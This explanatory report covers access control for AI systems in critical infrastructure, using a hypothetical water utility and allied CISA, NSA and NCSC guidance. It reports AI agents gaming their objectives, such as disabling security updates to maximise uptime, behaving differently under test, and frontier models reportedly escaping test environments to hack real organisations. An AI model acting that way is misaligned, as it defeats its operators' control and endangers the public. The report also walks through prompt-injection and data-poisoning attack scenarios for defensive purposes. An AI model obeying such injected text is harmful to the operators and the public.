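# Restricting who and what can access AI systems in critical infrastructure

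## What is being protected, and from whom

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure would seriously harm a country. The companies and public bodies that run them have long used statistical models and automatic controls. More recently they have added machine learning that predicts equipment failures, language models that process documents and records, and AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools without a person directing each step. All of these need data from the operator's networks, and agents also need permission to change things there. Access control means the rules and mechanisms that determine which person, program or device may do what to which resource. For AI in infrastructure, it has to limit both which people and programs can reach the AI system and what the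 AI system can reach.

Public evidence on how much infrastructure operators use AI is patchy. In early 2024, the federal agencies responsible for the 16 US infrastructure sectors identified more than 150 beneficial uses, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. The most common uses were predictive, and operators had mostly applied AI to work they had already partly automated. That count is almost three years old. Newton's *Building The Augmented Operator* describes how water and wastewater utilities are now expanding their remote control systems, analytics and AI. Some utilities have had to write rules for using AI. Charlotte Water, a US utility whose employees were worried about AI, involved them in writing a framework for its use, according to Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending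 Task*.

### Office networks and control networks

Operators distinguish information technology (IT), which handles information such as email, billing, payroll and documents, from operational technology (OT), which monitors or controls physical equipment. The fullest allied advice on putting AI into OT is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other American and allied agencies. Its definition of OT, taken from the US standards institute NIST, covers building management, fire control and door-access systems as well as industrial controls. An OT system counts as AI-enabled if it has at least one AI component.

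In a hypothetical city water utility, IT holds customer accounts, email and the maintenance schedule, while OT runs pumps, opens valves and sets the chlorine dose. An attacker who locks the billing system delays bills, but one who changes the chlorine dose may make people ill. OT is also harder to modernise because many sites depend on older equipment without standard data formats, and some control tasks have timing limits that an AI system may not meet.

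Engineers commonly use the Purdue model, named after the American university where it originated, to describe how the two kinds of network fit together. The model sorts devices and networks into levels from 0, the equipment in contact with the physical process, up to 5, the corporate network. The table gives an AI use at each level, with levels 4 and 5 combined as in the allied principles. The last column applies the model to the imaginary utility.

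| Level | What is there | An AI use that CISA lists | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators and other devices that interact with the physical process | Supplying data to train predictive models | Flow meters, chlorine sensors, valves |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process automatically | A lightweight, pre-trained model that detects anomalies on the spot | The controller for a single pump |
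| 2: local supervisory | Control software and operator screens for one process or line | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators | The screen that shows the treatment plant |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems covering all or part of the operation, including the "historian", a database of past readings | Predicting when equipment will need maintenance | Years of readings from every pump |
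| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Corporate IT | Agents and language models that improve business processes | Email, billing, work orders |

Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the control network. Language models, which an attacker can mislead with a few sentences of text, therefore tend to be furthest from the pumps, and much of the risk depends on how the levels are connected. A utility that lets an agent on the business network open work orders takes a modest risk. If it also gives that agent a login to the treatment plant's control screen, a program that reads strangers' emails could change the chlorine dose.

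The operational data sent to an AI system also needs protection. Network diagrams, equipment inventories and control logic stay useful to an attacker for a long time, and CISA asks operators to prioritize protecting them. Gathering operational data in one place for an AI model adds to the risk, because an attacker who obtains it can plan a more precise attack on the plant.

### Three questions about access

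Suppose the utility buys two AI systems. One is a model that predicts pump failures from readings in the historian. The other is a scheduling agent on the business network that reads maintenance requests and supplier emails, books repair crews and orders parts. "Restricting access" to either can mean three things.

One concern is who can reach the AI system. Control-room staff may only need to see its output, such as a pump model's predictions. An administrator has much more power and can retrain the model, replace it or change its settings. The vendor may keep a remote connection for updates, and some operational technology (OT) devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to work. An intruder who steals any of these people's passwords can do whatever that person could.

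Another is which data and software can reach it. Sensor readings flow into the pump model. The scheduling agent takes in emails, request forms, web search results and perhaps messages from other agents. Its tools also belong on this list, because they send text back when the agent calls them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from six agencies in five countries, warns that this text can carry arbitrary instructions to the model.

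Access restrictions also cover what the AI system itself can reach. The pump model needs to read old measurements but not to control the pumps. The utility can therefore use a push-based architecture, in which the control network sends data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing connection back in. The scheduling agent needs access to the work-order system, the crews' calendars, and purchasing up to some limit. If it makes an error or someone manipulates it, its permissions roughly limit the direct harm it can cause.

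A utility can handle one of these well and neglect the others. It might require strong logins from every employee who uses the scheduling agent but still let the agent read email from anyone. An agent with almost no permissions, however, needs less strict control over its inputs. The six agencies emphasize permissions because, in their account, an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

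### The basic terms

Authentication checks who is making a request, for instance with a password and a code from a phone. Authorisation determines what that requester may do. A control-room operator at the utility may authenticate successfully and still be refused when she tries to change the maximum chlorine dose, because her role does not allow it. Both steps depend on an identity, the verified name that a person, program or agent uses to make a request and that later appears in the log.

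Programs need identities as much as people do. An agent usually proves its identity with a secret key or token, which attackers can steal when an organisation leaves it unchanged, shares it among several agents or stores it badly. A thief with a scheduling agent's key looks like that agent to every system it uses. Detection software may also miss the theft, because its designers tune it to recognise normal behaviour and the thief is using the agent's identity.

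Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Organisations often grant more because it is convenient. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The system still works when permissions are too broad, so nobody has an immediate reason to narrow them.

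Zero trust is a design in which a system checks every request when it arrives, regardless of where it comes from. Older designs treated traffic from inside the company's own network as safe. Checking an AI agent's permissions only at start-up creates a related weakness, because an attacker who later takes over part of the agent can keep using the old approval.

Segmentation means dividing a network so that a break-in in one part does not give access to the rest. The utility would ordinarily put a buffer zone between its business network and its control network, and inspect traffic between the two there. Because segmentation does not depend on recognising the attacker, it is useful against someone with a stolen but valid password. But it does depend on traffic not bypassing the buffer zone, and a new AI system connected to both networks can easily provide a way around it.

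Prompt injection is a newer problem. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it has no dependable way to tell them apart. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in the material, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system, while in an indirect injection, the attacker plants them in an email, web page or document that the model will read later. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email containing hidden text that causes an agent monitoring an inbox to download malicious software.

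At the utility, an attacker might hide an instruction in a supplier's invoice, in white text on a white background, for the scheduling agent to email the maintenance calendar to an outside address. Authentication would not stop the email, because the request does come from the agent, and neither would authorisation if the agent is allowed to email anyone. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its own permissions for them. A rule that the agent can email only known suppliers would have stopped the leak to an unknown address, even if nobody noticed the white text.

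### Four threats

The most familiar threat is an outsider who breaks in using a stolen password, a software flaw or a vendor's remote connection. AI adds to this threat because each AI system an operator connects is another target, and attackers have AI agents of their own. In early December 2026, CISA reported AI-driven intrusions across government and critical infrastructure and urged tighter access controls (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). Defenders are better placed against outsiders than against the other threats, because an outsider starts with no permissions and must get past both authentication and segmentation.

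An insider or vendor who misuses access starts with a valid account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an invented case in which a company gives an agent broad permission to write files so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply the latest update everywhere and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The employee is not in the group with authority over those logs, but the agent's permissions are broad enough and it does not check whose request it is carrying out. The agent thus extends the powers of someone whose own account has sensible limits. At the water utility, a contractor who services the pump model could gain similar extra access if the model's account could also read the network diagrams.

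Corrupted data or instructions can reach a model without anyone breaking into it, through prompt injection or data poisoning. An injected instruction acts when the model reads it, and limits on the agent's permissions can contain it. In data poisoning, false or malicious training data degrades or biases the model's later decisions. For example, someone who tampered with a flow meter while a utility was collecting training data could leave it with a model that treats a failing pump as healthy. The model may give wrong advice for as long as it stays in use. Because a person then acts on that advice, restricting what the model itself can do does not help much, so the utility has to control who can alter the training data. CISA and its partners also mention inadvertent poisoning.

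Finally, an AI system may exceed its task unprompted. An agent told to maximise a server's running time might switch off security updates because they require a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming, because the agent meets its target in a way that makes the server less safe. The agent's login is valid and its data is accurate, so only limits on what it can do, and monitoring by people or programs, can stop it. Testing beforehand gives limited assurance, because agents based on language models may behave differently when they are being tested.

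For some time the evidence for this last threat came mainly from experiments and thought experiments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have taken place. The models were among the most capable in existence and were being tested by the companies that built them. The incidents show that an AI system can go well beyond its assigned limits and do damage. They don't show how often a scheduling agent in a water utility would do so, and nobody seems to have published a rate.

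### How the US government sorted the risks in 2024

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, had sorted the risks differently. SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* describes the three categories in DHS's April 2024 guidelines for infrastructure operators. "Attacks using AI" are physical or cyber attacks on infrastructure that AI helps to plan, enhance or scale. "Attacks targeting AI systems" are attacks on the AI that supports infrastructure. "Failures in AI design and implementation" are shortcomings in how people plan, build or run an AI tool that lead to malfunctions or other unintended consequences.

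These categories classify events by AI's role as weapon, target or source of the fault, while the four threats differ by who or what is misusing access. The two schemes overlap but don't match one to one. If an outsider uses an AI agent to break into the utility's billing system, that is an attack using AI, even if the utility owns no AI. Breaking in by hand to steal the pump model is an attack targeting AI. Examples in this second category, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets*, include manipulation of a model's data, interruption of its service, and "inversion and extraction", which means recovering private training data from a model or copying the model itself. Most cases of corrupted data and instructions belong in this category.

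The DHS scheme does not distinguish between outsiders and insiders. That may not matter in a general list of risks, but it matters for access control because the measures that keep a stranger out do not stop a vendor with a valid login.

An AI system that exceeds its task fits best, though imperfectly, in the category of failures in design and implementation. Hogan Lovells lists supply chain vulnerabilities, poor maintenance, too much or too little reliance on AI, brittleness and statistical bias as examples, and most of these concern tools that give bad answers or stop working. Security Intelligence, a site owned by IBM, reports that the guidelines also name autonomy as a common form of failure, which is closer to the problem of a system exceeding its task. The emphasis on bad answers and breakdowns is understandable for early 2024, when the sector agencies still thought AI in complex operations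 was in the future. The category also includes problems that access rules can't fix, such as bias in a model.

### The agencies and their vocabulary

Five national bodies appear repeatedly in the guidance. CISA is the American national coordinator for critical infrastructure security. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, has a centre for AI security. The others are the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which works through its Australian Cyber Security Centre, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre). They often publish jointly, and agencies from New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands have joined some of the documents. Most of their guidance is voluntary. CISA and its partners say their December 2025 principles impose no requirements, so operators can ignore them without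 penalty and need not prove that they comply. Operators of the North American power grid, however, must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards.

CISA's position has weakened. In October 2026 it published a strategy with a year-long schedule for reviewing its services while it rebuilds after staffing cuts (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). A week later Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that CISA had been absent from public discussion of the new task force, which is meant to address AI's cyber security risks. Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

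Since the autumn of 2026, American documents have also used the name "super intelligence", or "SI", for artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump ordered the change in an executive order signed on 29 September and announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to federal agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. Until Congress acts, SI has the same meaning as AI in existing federal law, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people.

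CISA and its partners used the same legal definition in December 2025, so the new name does not change which technology is covered. The name is easy to misunderstand, because "superintelligence" in the AI industry usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, whereas under the order the water utility's pump model is an SI system. Usage remains mixed even within the government. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same State Department web page. CISA and the NSA adopted the new term in their October 2026 guidance on testing AI agents, where "SI systems" refers to the models that other countries' agencies still call AI.

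## The 2024 allied guidance on deploying AI systems securely

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is an early and detailed guide to protecting the AI system itself. NSA published it that April with CISA, the FBI and the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber agencies, before the allied agencies wrote about control networks or AI agents. It was the first release from NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. The document is more than two and a half years old, but later allied guidance still cites it.

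The 2024 guidance built on *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which CISA and Britain's NCSC published in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. Those guidelines were mainly for companies that build AI systems, including products based on other companies' models, and covered design, development, deployment and operation. The 2024 guidance expanded on the last two stages for organisations that install systems built by others.

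The NSA (2024) intended the advice for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. It covers AI that an organisation runs on its own premises or in a private cloud, and excludes AI that another company runs for it. It would cover the hypothetical water utility's use of a pump-failure model that the utility bought and ran on its own servers, but not its staff's use of a chatbot on a vendor's website. Most of the measures are established security practice applied to AI. The agencies did not report testing how well these measures protect a working AI system.

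### Why model weights need separate protection

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to an input. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies these files can usually run the model on their own computers. The 2023 guidelines call copying the weights direct access, as opposed to indirect access, in which an attacker sends the model queries and learns from the answers.

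Almost every other access measure, including logins, usage limits, input filters and logs, works only when a request reaches the operator's system. Someone who steals a copy of the model's weights can run the model without sending requests to that system. The operator cannot see what the thief asks, block the thief's account or take the copy back. This is why the NSA and its partners treat the weights as a separate asset and call them "the essence of the AI system".

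The value of a stolen copy depends on the model. A leading AI company's weights are the product of a very expensive training run. The utility's pump model would be worth little on the market, but an attacker who had it could privately try thousands of false sensor readings until one made a failing pump look healthy, then use that reading against the real plant. The attacker could also try to recover operating data used in training, or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Anyone can already retrain an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the resulting risks. If the utility used such a model unaltered, it would have no reason to keep the weights secret, but it would still need to stop anyone from changing its copy.

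The 2024 guidance recommends several barriers against theft of a model's weights. Only a few privileged users should have access to the weights, under two-person control, so that neither a dishonest employee nor a thief with one stolen password can take them alone. The operator should encrypt the files and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, so that a stolen disk or backup is useless by itself. The agencies also recommend storing the weights in a protected vault or a "highly restricted zone", a separate part of the network with its own defences. Where feasible, operators should disable hardware connections they don't need and guard against side channels, such as electromagnetic emissions that reveal what a computer is processing.

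Encrypting stored files does not protect the copy that a computer loads into memory to answer requests, so the machine that runs the model also needs guarding. Even specialist companies find this hard. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December on how well the two companies protect their model weights. Two people familiar with the matter placed both at or just below level 3 of 5 on a scale from the research institute RAND. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. A water utility is unlikely to do better against the same hackers, although its model would interest them less.

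### Administrators and users

The main danger of a stolen administrator account is that an attacker can replace the model or change its settings while the system appears to work normally. The NSA guidance therefore separates administrators from ordinary users. Administrators should log in with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They should also work from a privileged access workstation, a computer reserved for administrative tasks so that a malicious email or website is less likely to compromise it.

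The agencies ask for phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication for access to information and services more generally. An attacker can trick an employee into typing a texted code into a fake login page, then use the code on the real one. A physical security key that works only with the genuine site prevents this.

The guidance also recommends that operators base permissions on each person's role or, preferably, on attributes. Under a role-based rule, every maintenance engineer at the utility might be able to see the pump model's predictions. An attribute-based rule could also require that the engineer is on shift and using a company computer, which makes a stolen password less useful. If an attacker gets in anyway, the operator should be able to block a suspect user immediately or cut all inbound connections to the model.

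### The programming interface

An application programming interface (API) lets other programs send requests to the model. Even without the model's weights, an attacker who can use the API may be able to ask enough questions to build an imitation of the model or infer what was in its training data. The attacker can also submit a prompt injection.

The 2024 guidance recommends authentication and authorisation for every use of the interface, encrypted connections, and answers that contain only the data the task requires. The pump model might return "inspect this week" instead of a precise failure probability for every component, which would give someone trying to copy the model less data. Operators should also check and clean all input. This is easier for numbers than for language, because a program can reject an impossible water pressure but may not detect a malicious sentence in a supplier's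 invoice.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American AI models by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The agencies say the companies have made millions of requests since at least late 2024, spread across cloud providers, resellers and proxies to avoid detection at any single point. Distillation requires only access to the model's interface, so guarding the weights does not prevent it, and a limit on each account's requests does little when the attacker has many accounts. The utility can spot such an attack more easily because its pump model has a few dozen known users and no public sign-up, so an unfamiliar account or a sudden flood of requests would stand out.

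### Logs and file checks

Logging helps an operator notice attacks that other measures have not prevented. The NSA and its partners recommend recording the model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and setting up automatic alerts. Rapid or repetitive inputs may mean a program is probing the model. The agencies also recommend backup storage that nobody can alter, especially for logs, so that an intruder cannot erase the evidence. Access to the logs needs limits too, since they may contain confidential prompts and answers. The NCSC guidelines had already told developers to treat logs as sensitive.

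Before running a model, the operator checks its files for tampering by comparing their cryptographic hash or digital signature with the supplier's. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. A signature also shows who issued the file. The 2024 guidance adds that operators should archive each release and keep its hash in a separate secure vault, because an intruder who could change both could make them match.

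The 2023 guidelines warn that imported model weights may allow an attacker to run commands on the computer that loads them, and advise treating the weights as untrusted code. The 2024 guidance tells operators to inspect a new model in a secure development zone, with approved scanning tools if available, before running it on the company's network. Operators should also be able to return quickly to the last known good version.

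A matching hash shows only that the utility received the file its supplier published. If someone corrupted the training data before the supplier built the model, the hash will still match.

### Who may change the data

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the same partners except Canada, covers that earlier stage. It explicitly builds on the 2024 guidance, and its intended readers include infrastructure operators. Data poisoning lets an attacker change a model's decisions without accessing the stored weights.

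The agencies recommend a chain of signed records. An organisation checks a dataset on arrival and signs the original. Anyone who later revises the data signs the revision, which the database adds as a new entry while keeping the old one. Before each training run, the organisation verifies the database's certificate, and if the check fails, it stops the training and audits the whole database. At the utility, an engineer who corrected a month of faulty flow readings would leave a signed entry, and anyone who later secretly altered those readings would cause a mismatch.

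Signatures show who recorded the data and whether it was later changed, but not whether it was accurate to begin with. If someone has tampered with a flow meter, the utility will sign the false readings. The guidance therefore also recommends checking for statistical anomalies before training, though this may miss readings that are only slightly wrong. The utility would still need to control physical access to its meters.

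Large language models are harder to check because their developers often train them on material from the web. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys an expired address can replace the content there. The agencies cite research that found an effective attack on one such dataset could cost as little as $60. An operator that buys the finished model cannot inspect all its training data. The guidance suggests asking the supplier to certify that the data contained nothing known to be compromised, but this does not cover compromised data the supplier failed to find.

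Once a model is in use, the operator also has to monitor the data it receives. Inputs change for innocent reasons, which engineers call data drift, and the model gradually becomes less accurate. The agencies' rule of thumb is that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. The rule can fail in both cases, because one of the guidance's examples of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres, would be abrupt, and a patient attacker could alter readings gradually. A sudden change is a good reason to investigate but does not identify the cause.

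### The British code and the European standard

The next step was to turn advice into requirements that a buyer or auditor could check. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published in January, builds on the 2023 guidelines and sets out 13 principles. The government submitted it to ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and related technology. ETSI (2025) published a technical specification that April and adopted a full European standard in December, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

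The standard divides responsibility among developers, "system operators" that install or maintain AI, and "data custodians" that control data permissions. A utility that adapted a model for its own use would be both a developer and a system operator. In the table, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| What the provision covers | What the organisation has to do | Who is responsible | Force |
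|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system's access to other systems | Grant only the permissions it needs to function, and assess their risk | Developers and system operators | Shall |
| Interfaces, models, data and training processes | Evaluate existing access controls and identify suitable measures | Developers and system operators | Shall |
| Interfaces offered to outsiders | Apply controls against attacks, such as limits on the rate of requests | Developers | Shall |
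| Development and tuning | Use separate environments with least privilege, and keep non-public training data there | Developers | Shall |
| Sensitive data, such as training and test data | Prevent unauthorised access | Everyone involved, including users | Shall |
| Weights that could be confidential | Put "proportionate protections" in place | Developers | Shall |
| Model components supplied to others | Release hashes so that recipients can verify them | Developers | Shall |
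| Changes to system prompts and other settings | Keep an audit log | Developers | Should |
| Actions by the system and its users | Log them | System operators | Shall |

The first row is the most important addition for infrastructure because it covers what the AI system can reach, while most of the 2024 guidance is about who can access the system. The standard is much less specific about protecting model weights than the NSA document is. Developers have to judge whether "proportionate protections" means two-person control and a hardware vault or something far simpler.

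Although the standard uses the word "shall", it does not by itself impose a legal duty on operators. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025 and lists no European directive or regulation as its basis. An operator can still require compliance when it buys an AI system, and ETSI has a companion specification for assessing whether a system conforms.

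### A model that only answers

The 2024 guidance assumes that an AI system receives a request and returns an answer. It distinguishes users from administrators but has no category for an AI system that uses other systems. It describes AI as part of an organisation's information technology and does not mention AI agents or industrial control equipment.

The NCSC guidelines briefly raised the problem in 2023. They advise developers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, such as changing files or sending output to an outside system, and to add fail-safes outside the AI if necessary. This advice is in the section on design, and the 2024 guidance expanded only the sections on deployment and operation, which may explain why the point received so little attention. The 2024 guidance recommends running models in isolated environments and managing risks "to and from the AI system", but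 does not explain how to decide what an AI system may do.

The omission matters for the utility's scheduling agent. An invoice with a hidden instruction could make the agent email the maintenance calendar to an outsider, even if the weights were secure, their hash matched and the administrator had used a security key. The log would record the leak but not prevent it. The agencies did not address agents' permissions in detail until May 2026.

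Physical equipment raises a different problem, which the allied principles for control networks addressed in December 2025. Restoring an earlier version of a model may correct a bad forecast, but it cannot remove an overdose of chlorine that has already entered the water. Disconnecting inbound connections in an emergency also protects only against people reaching the model. If the model can send commands to a chlorine pump, the operator must also be able to cut the outbound connection and keep the pump running safely without the model.

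## The December 2025 principles for AI in operational technology

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies published their principles for AI in control networks on 3 December 2025. The 2024 guidance mostly covered who could reach a model. The principles also cover how a model connects to the plant, how much it may change there, and what keeps the equipment running if the model fails. The agencies do not report any trials of the advice. BP, Cisco, four security companies and some Australian infrastructure operators contributed to it, and some of these companies sell the kind of monitoring products the agencies recommend.

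The agencies want operators to first ask whether they need AI at all. An established technology may do the job, and an AI system adds hardware, software and connections that someone has to maintain and defend. If the hypothetical water utility replaces a cheap pump seal every two years and the pump rarely fails, it has little reason to buy a model that predicts when the seal will wear out.

### Sending data out instead of letting the AI in

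A model that predicts failures needs readings from the plant. It can pull them from the plant's database, or the plant can send copies out. Pulling requires an opening in the control network's defences through which an outside computer can start a connection, and an intruder can use the same opening. CISA and its partners therefore prefer push-based or "brokered" designs, which send out only the readings or summaries that the model needs. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, published in October 2024 by the Australian agency ASD's ACSC and its partners, already included the rule that control networks should push data out.

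The December document gives this advice in a few sentences, but most of the same agencies explained the engineering a month later in NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. In their design, the historian inside the control network sends a copy of its data, in one direction only, to a second historian in the buffer zone. Business systems query the second historian through an interface with strong authentication and never contact the original. The copy in the buffer zone is one form of what CISA and its partners call an audited staging buffer, a holding area where the operator can record and inspect outgoing data.

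"Push-based" covers arrangements that differ widely in security. In a weak version, a computer in the control network opens an ordinary two-way connection to the outside and sends its readings. Outsiders cannot start a connection, but they can reply, and a malicious reply might exploit a flaw in the program that receives it. A stricter version uses a protocol that needs no replies, along with firewall rules that block incoming traffic. Someone can still undo those rules by misconfiguring the firewall or taking it over.

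The strictest version uses a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel only one way. The NCSC suggests considering hardware controls like this where the threat or the risk is high. A diode guarantees only the direction of the data, not that the data is true or safe to open. The NCSC also warns against installing two diodes facing opposite ways with software to coordinate them, because this restores two-way communication and leaves software on the trusted side to handle untrusted content. During an attack, the utility can cut every other connection to the plant and still receive its readings through the diode.

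People sometimes need remote access, for example when a supplier has to repair the AI system. The December principles treat the AI system like any other new equipment in the plant. Each new remote connection needs approval and must go through the existing buffer zone or jump host, a hardened computer that a remote engineer must log in to before going further. The NCSC adds that operators should enable this access only when someone needs it. A supplier that installs its own permanent remote link creates a second entrance, which the utility's security staff may not be watching. A single entrance is easier to watch, but an attacker who takes over the jump host may gain access to everything behind it, so the operator has to keep the jump host updated.

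### A generator connected in two ways

CISA and its partners include a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts failures in an industrial generator. The system is meant to detect potential failures 30 days in advance. The operator would count the project a success if downtime fell by 25%, maintenance costs fell by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness rose by 10%. Nobody has tested these targets on a real generator.

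The model needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and it must process large amounts of data in near-real time. The assessment also requires the operator to protect the collected data in storage and in transit, log any access or changes, keep data collection below 80% of the network's bandwidth, and ensure false alarms are rare. It does not specify how the AI system should connect to the generator.

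Suppose the water utility owns the generator and uses it as backup power for its pumps. In one design, the supplier's AI server has a standing connection into the control network. It logs in to the historian to pull readings, and the supplier uses the same connection to adjust settings on the generator's monitoring computer. In the other design, the historian pushes generator readings through a diode to a copy in the buffer zone. The AI system reads the copy and sends its predictions to a maintenance engineer, who decides what to do. An intruder who took over the AI system would have the following options.

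| What the intruder might try | Standing inbound connection | Data pushed out only |
|---|---|---|
| Read the generator's past readings | Yes | Yes, those the utility has exported |
| Read other plant data, such as network diagrams | Possibly, depending on the account's permissions | Only if the utility has exported it |
| Look for other devices on the control network | Yes, as far as the internal firewalls allow | No |
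| Change the generator's settings or stop it | Possibly, through the monitoring computer | No |
| Slow the control network with excessive requests | Yes | No |
| Stop the predictions | Yes | Yes |
| Issue false warnings, so that the utility replaces good parts | Yes | Yes |
| Report that a failing generator is healthy | Yes | Yes |

A utility could block several of the attacks in the middle column by making the AI system's account read-only and separating the generator from other equipment. Those measures work as long as staff configure them correctly and nobody relaxes them during a repair. The push-only design does not depend on these measures, because the AI system has no route back into the plant. It may still have routes into other systems, such as the business network, which the utility has to close separately.

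The push-only design has very little downside in this case. A forecast of a failure in 30 days does not have to reach the generator within a second, and the utility can send readings out continuously if the model needs them. The utility could pursue the same targets for downtime and maintenance costs with either design.

Pushing data out does not prevent the attacks in the last three rows. The fictional assessment lists only one of them as a risk, premature replacement of equipment. It omits the opposite error, in which the model fails to predict a failure. That error is probably worse for a backup generator, because the utility may discover it during a power cut.

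The push-only design is also complicated by the agencies' advice that the dashboards tracking the AI system's performance should ideally go on the control room's existing operator screens, which belong to the control network. If the model runs outside that network, its results have to come back in to reach those screens. The simplest solution is a separate screen in the control room that has no connection to the plant. The utility could instead run the model inside the control network, or install a gateway that admits only a few numbers in a fixed format, a kind of check the NCSC recommends at network boundaries. A gateway exposes far less than an open connection, but the design is then no longer strictly one-way.

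### Identity, approval and fallback

An operator also needs to know what the AI system did. CISA and its partners advise logging its decisions under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. If the generator model used the account of the engineer who installed it, an investigator looking at forty overnight changes could not tell which ones she had made. The agencies also want operators to track how much data each device and identity sends out of the network. A prediction model that normally sends a few numbers a day would then stand out if it began sending network diagrams.

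The guidance on control depends on whether the AI system gives advice or directly affects equipment. The agencies suggest putting advice through the operator's existing process for approving changes. When the generator model recommends a new bearing, a supervisor would review the recommendation as if an engineer had made it. The agencies are more cautious about AI that changes how equipment runs, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They advise operators to limit such control unless a person is in the loop. The system might have to pause for a person's decision when a reading crosses a safety threshold, when another sensor gives a conflicting reading, or when the equipment is about to change state, for example from running to stopped.

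The NCSC is stricter about some systems. It advises that monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over equipment. Under that rule, the generator model should have no permission to stop the generator, even with a supervisor's approval. The supervisor would have to stop it through the normal controls. This rule is better for prediction models because it does not rely on the approval step working, and the models do not need direct control to make predictions.

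If the AI system fails, the process has to return to conventional automation or manual control. CISA and its partners advise operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before they switch, and to include the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and emergency procedures. Returning to conventional automation only works if the conventional controller is still installed and can get its readings without going through the AI system. Manual control requires staff who can still run the plant by hand. The NCSC asks whether the operator has tested its procedure for manual intervention, which the utility could do by switching the AI off during a normal working day.

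### Language models and safety decisions

CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in control networks. They use "safety" to mean preventing physical harm to people, property, equipment or the environment. Safety decisions include deciding to shut down a generator that is spinning too fast and deciding that the chlorine level in drinking water is safe.

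Their main reason is that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own. A language model can invent a false answer that looks as plausible as a true one, so the operator has no obvious warning. Developers also usually build some randomness into these models, so the same readings can produce different answers. Turning the randomness off would make the answers more consistent, but they could still be wrong.

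Checking and certifying such a model is also hard. Engineers can test a conventional shutdown device at its limit and explain exactly why it acted, but they often cannot trace how a language model reached a decision. The agencies consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions would be adequate for control networks. AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, unlike conventional shutdown devices.

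A safety system has to work in rare emergencies that may look unlike anything in the tests, so a low average error rate is weak evidence that a model should make safety decisions. This holds even if models, which have improved a great deal since December 2025, make fewer mistakes than the people in the control room. Many shutdown decisions are also simple. A device that stops a generator above a fixed speed needs to compare two numbers, and a language model adds ways to fail without improving the comparison. The case for using one is stronger in complicated emergencies with no simple rule, but those are also the hardest to test. The agencies' "almost certainly" allows for the possibility that someone will produce convincing evidence.

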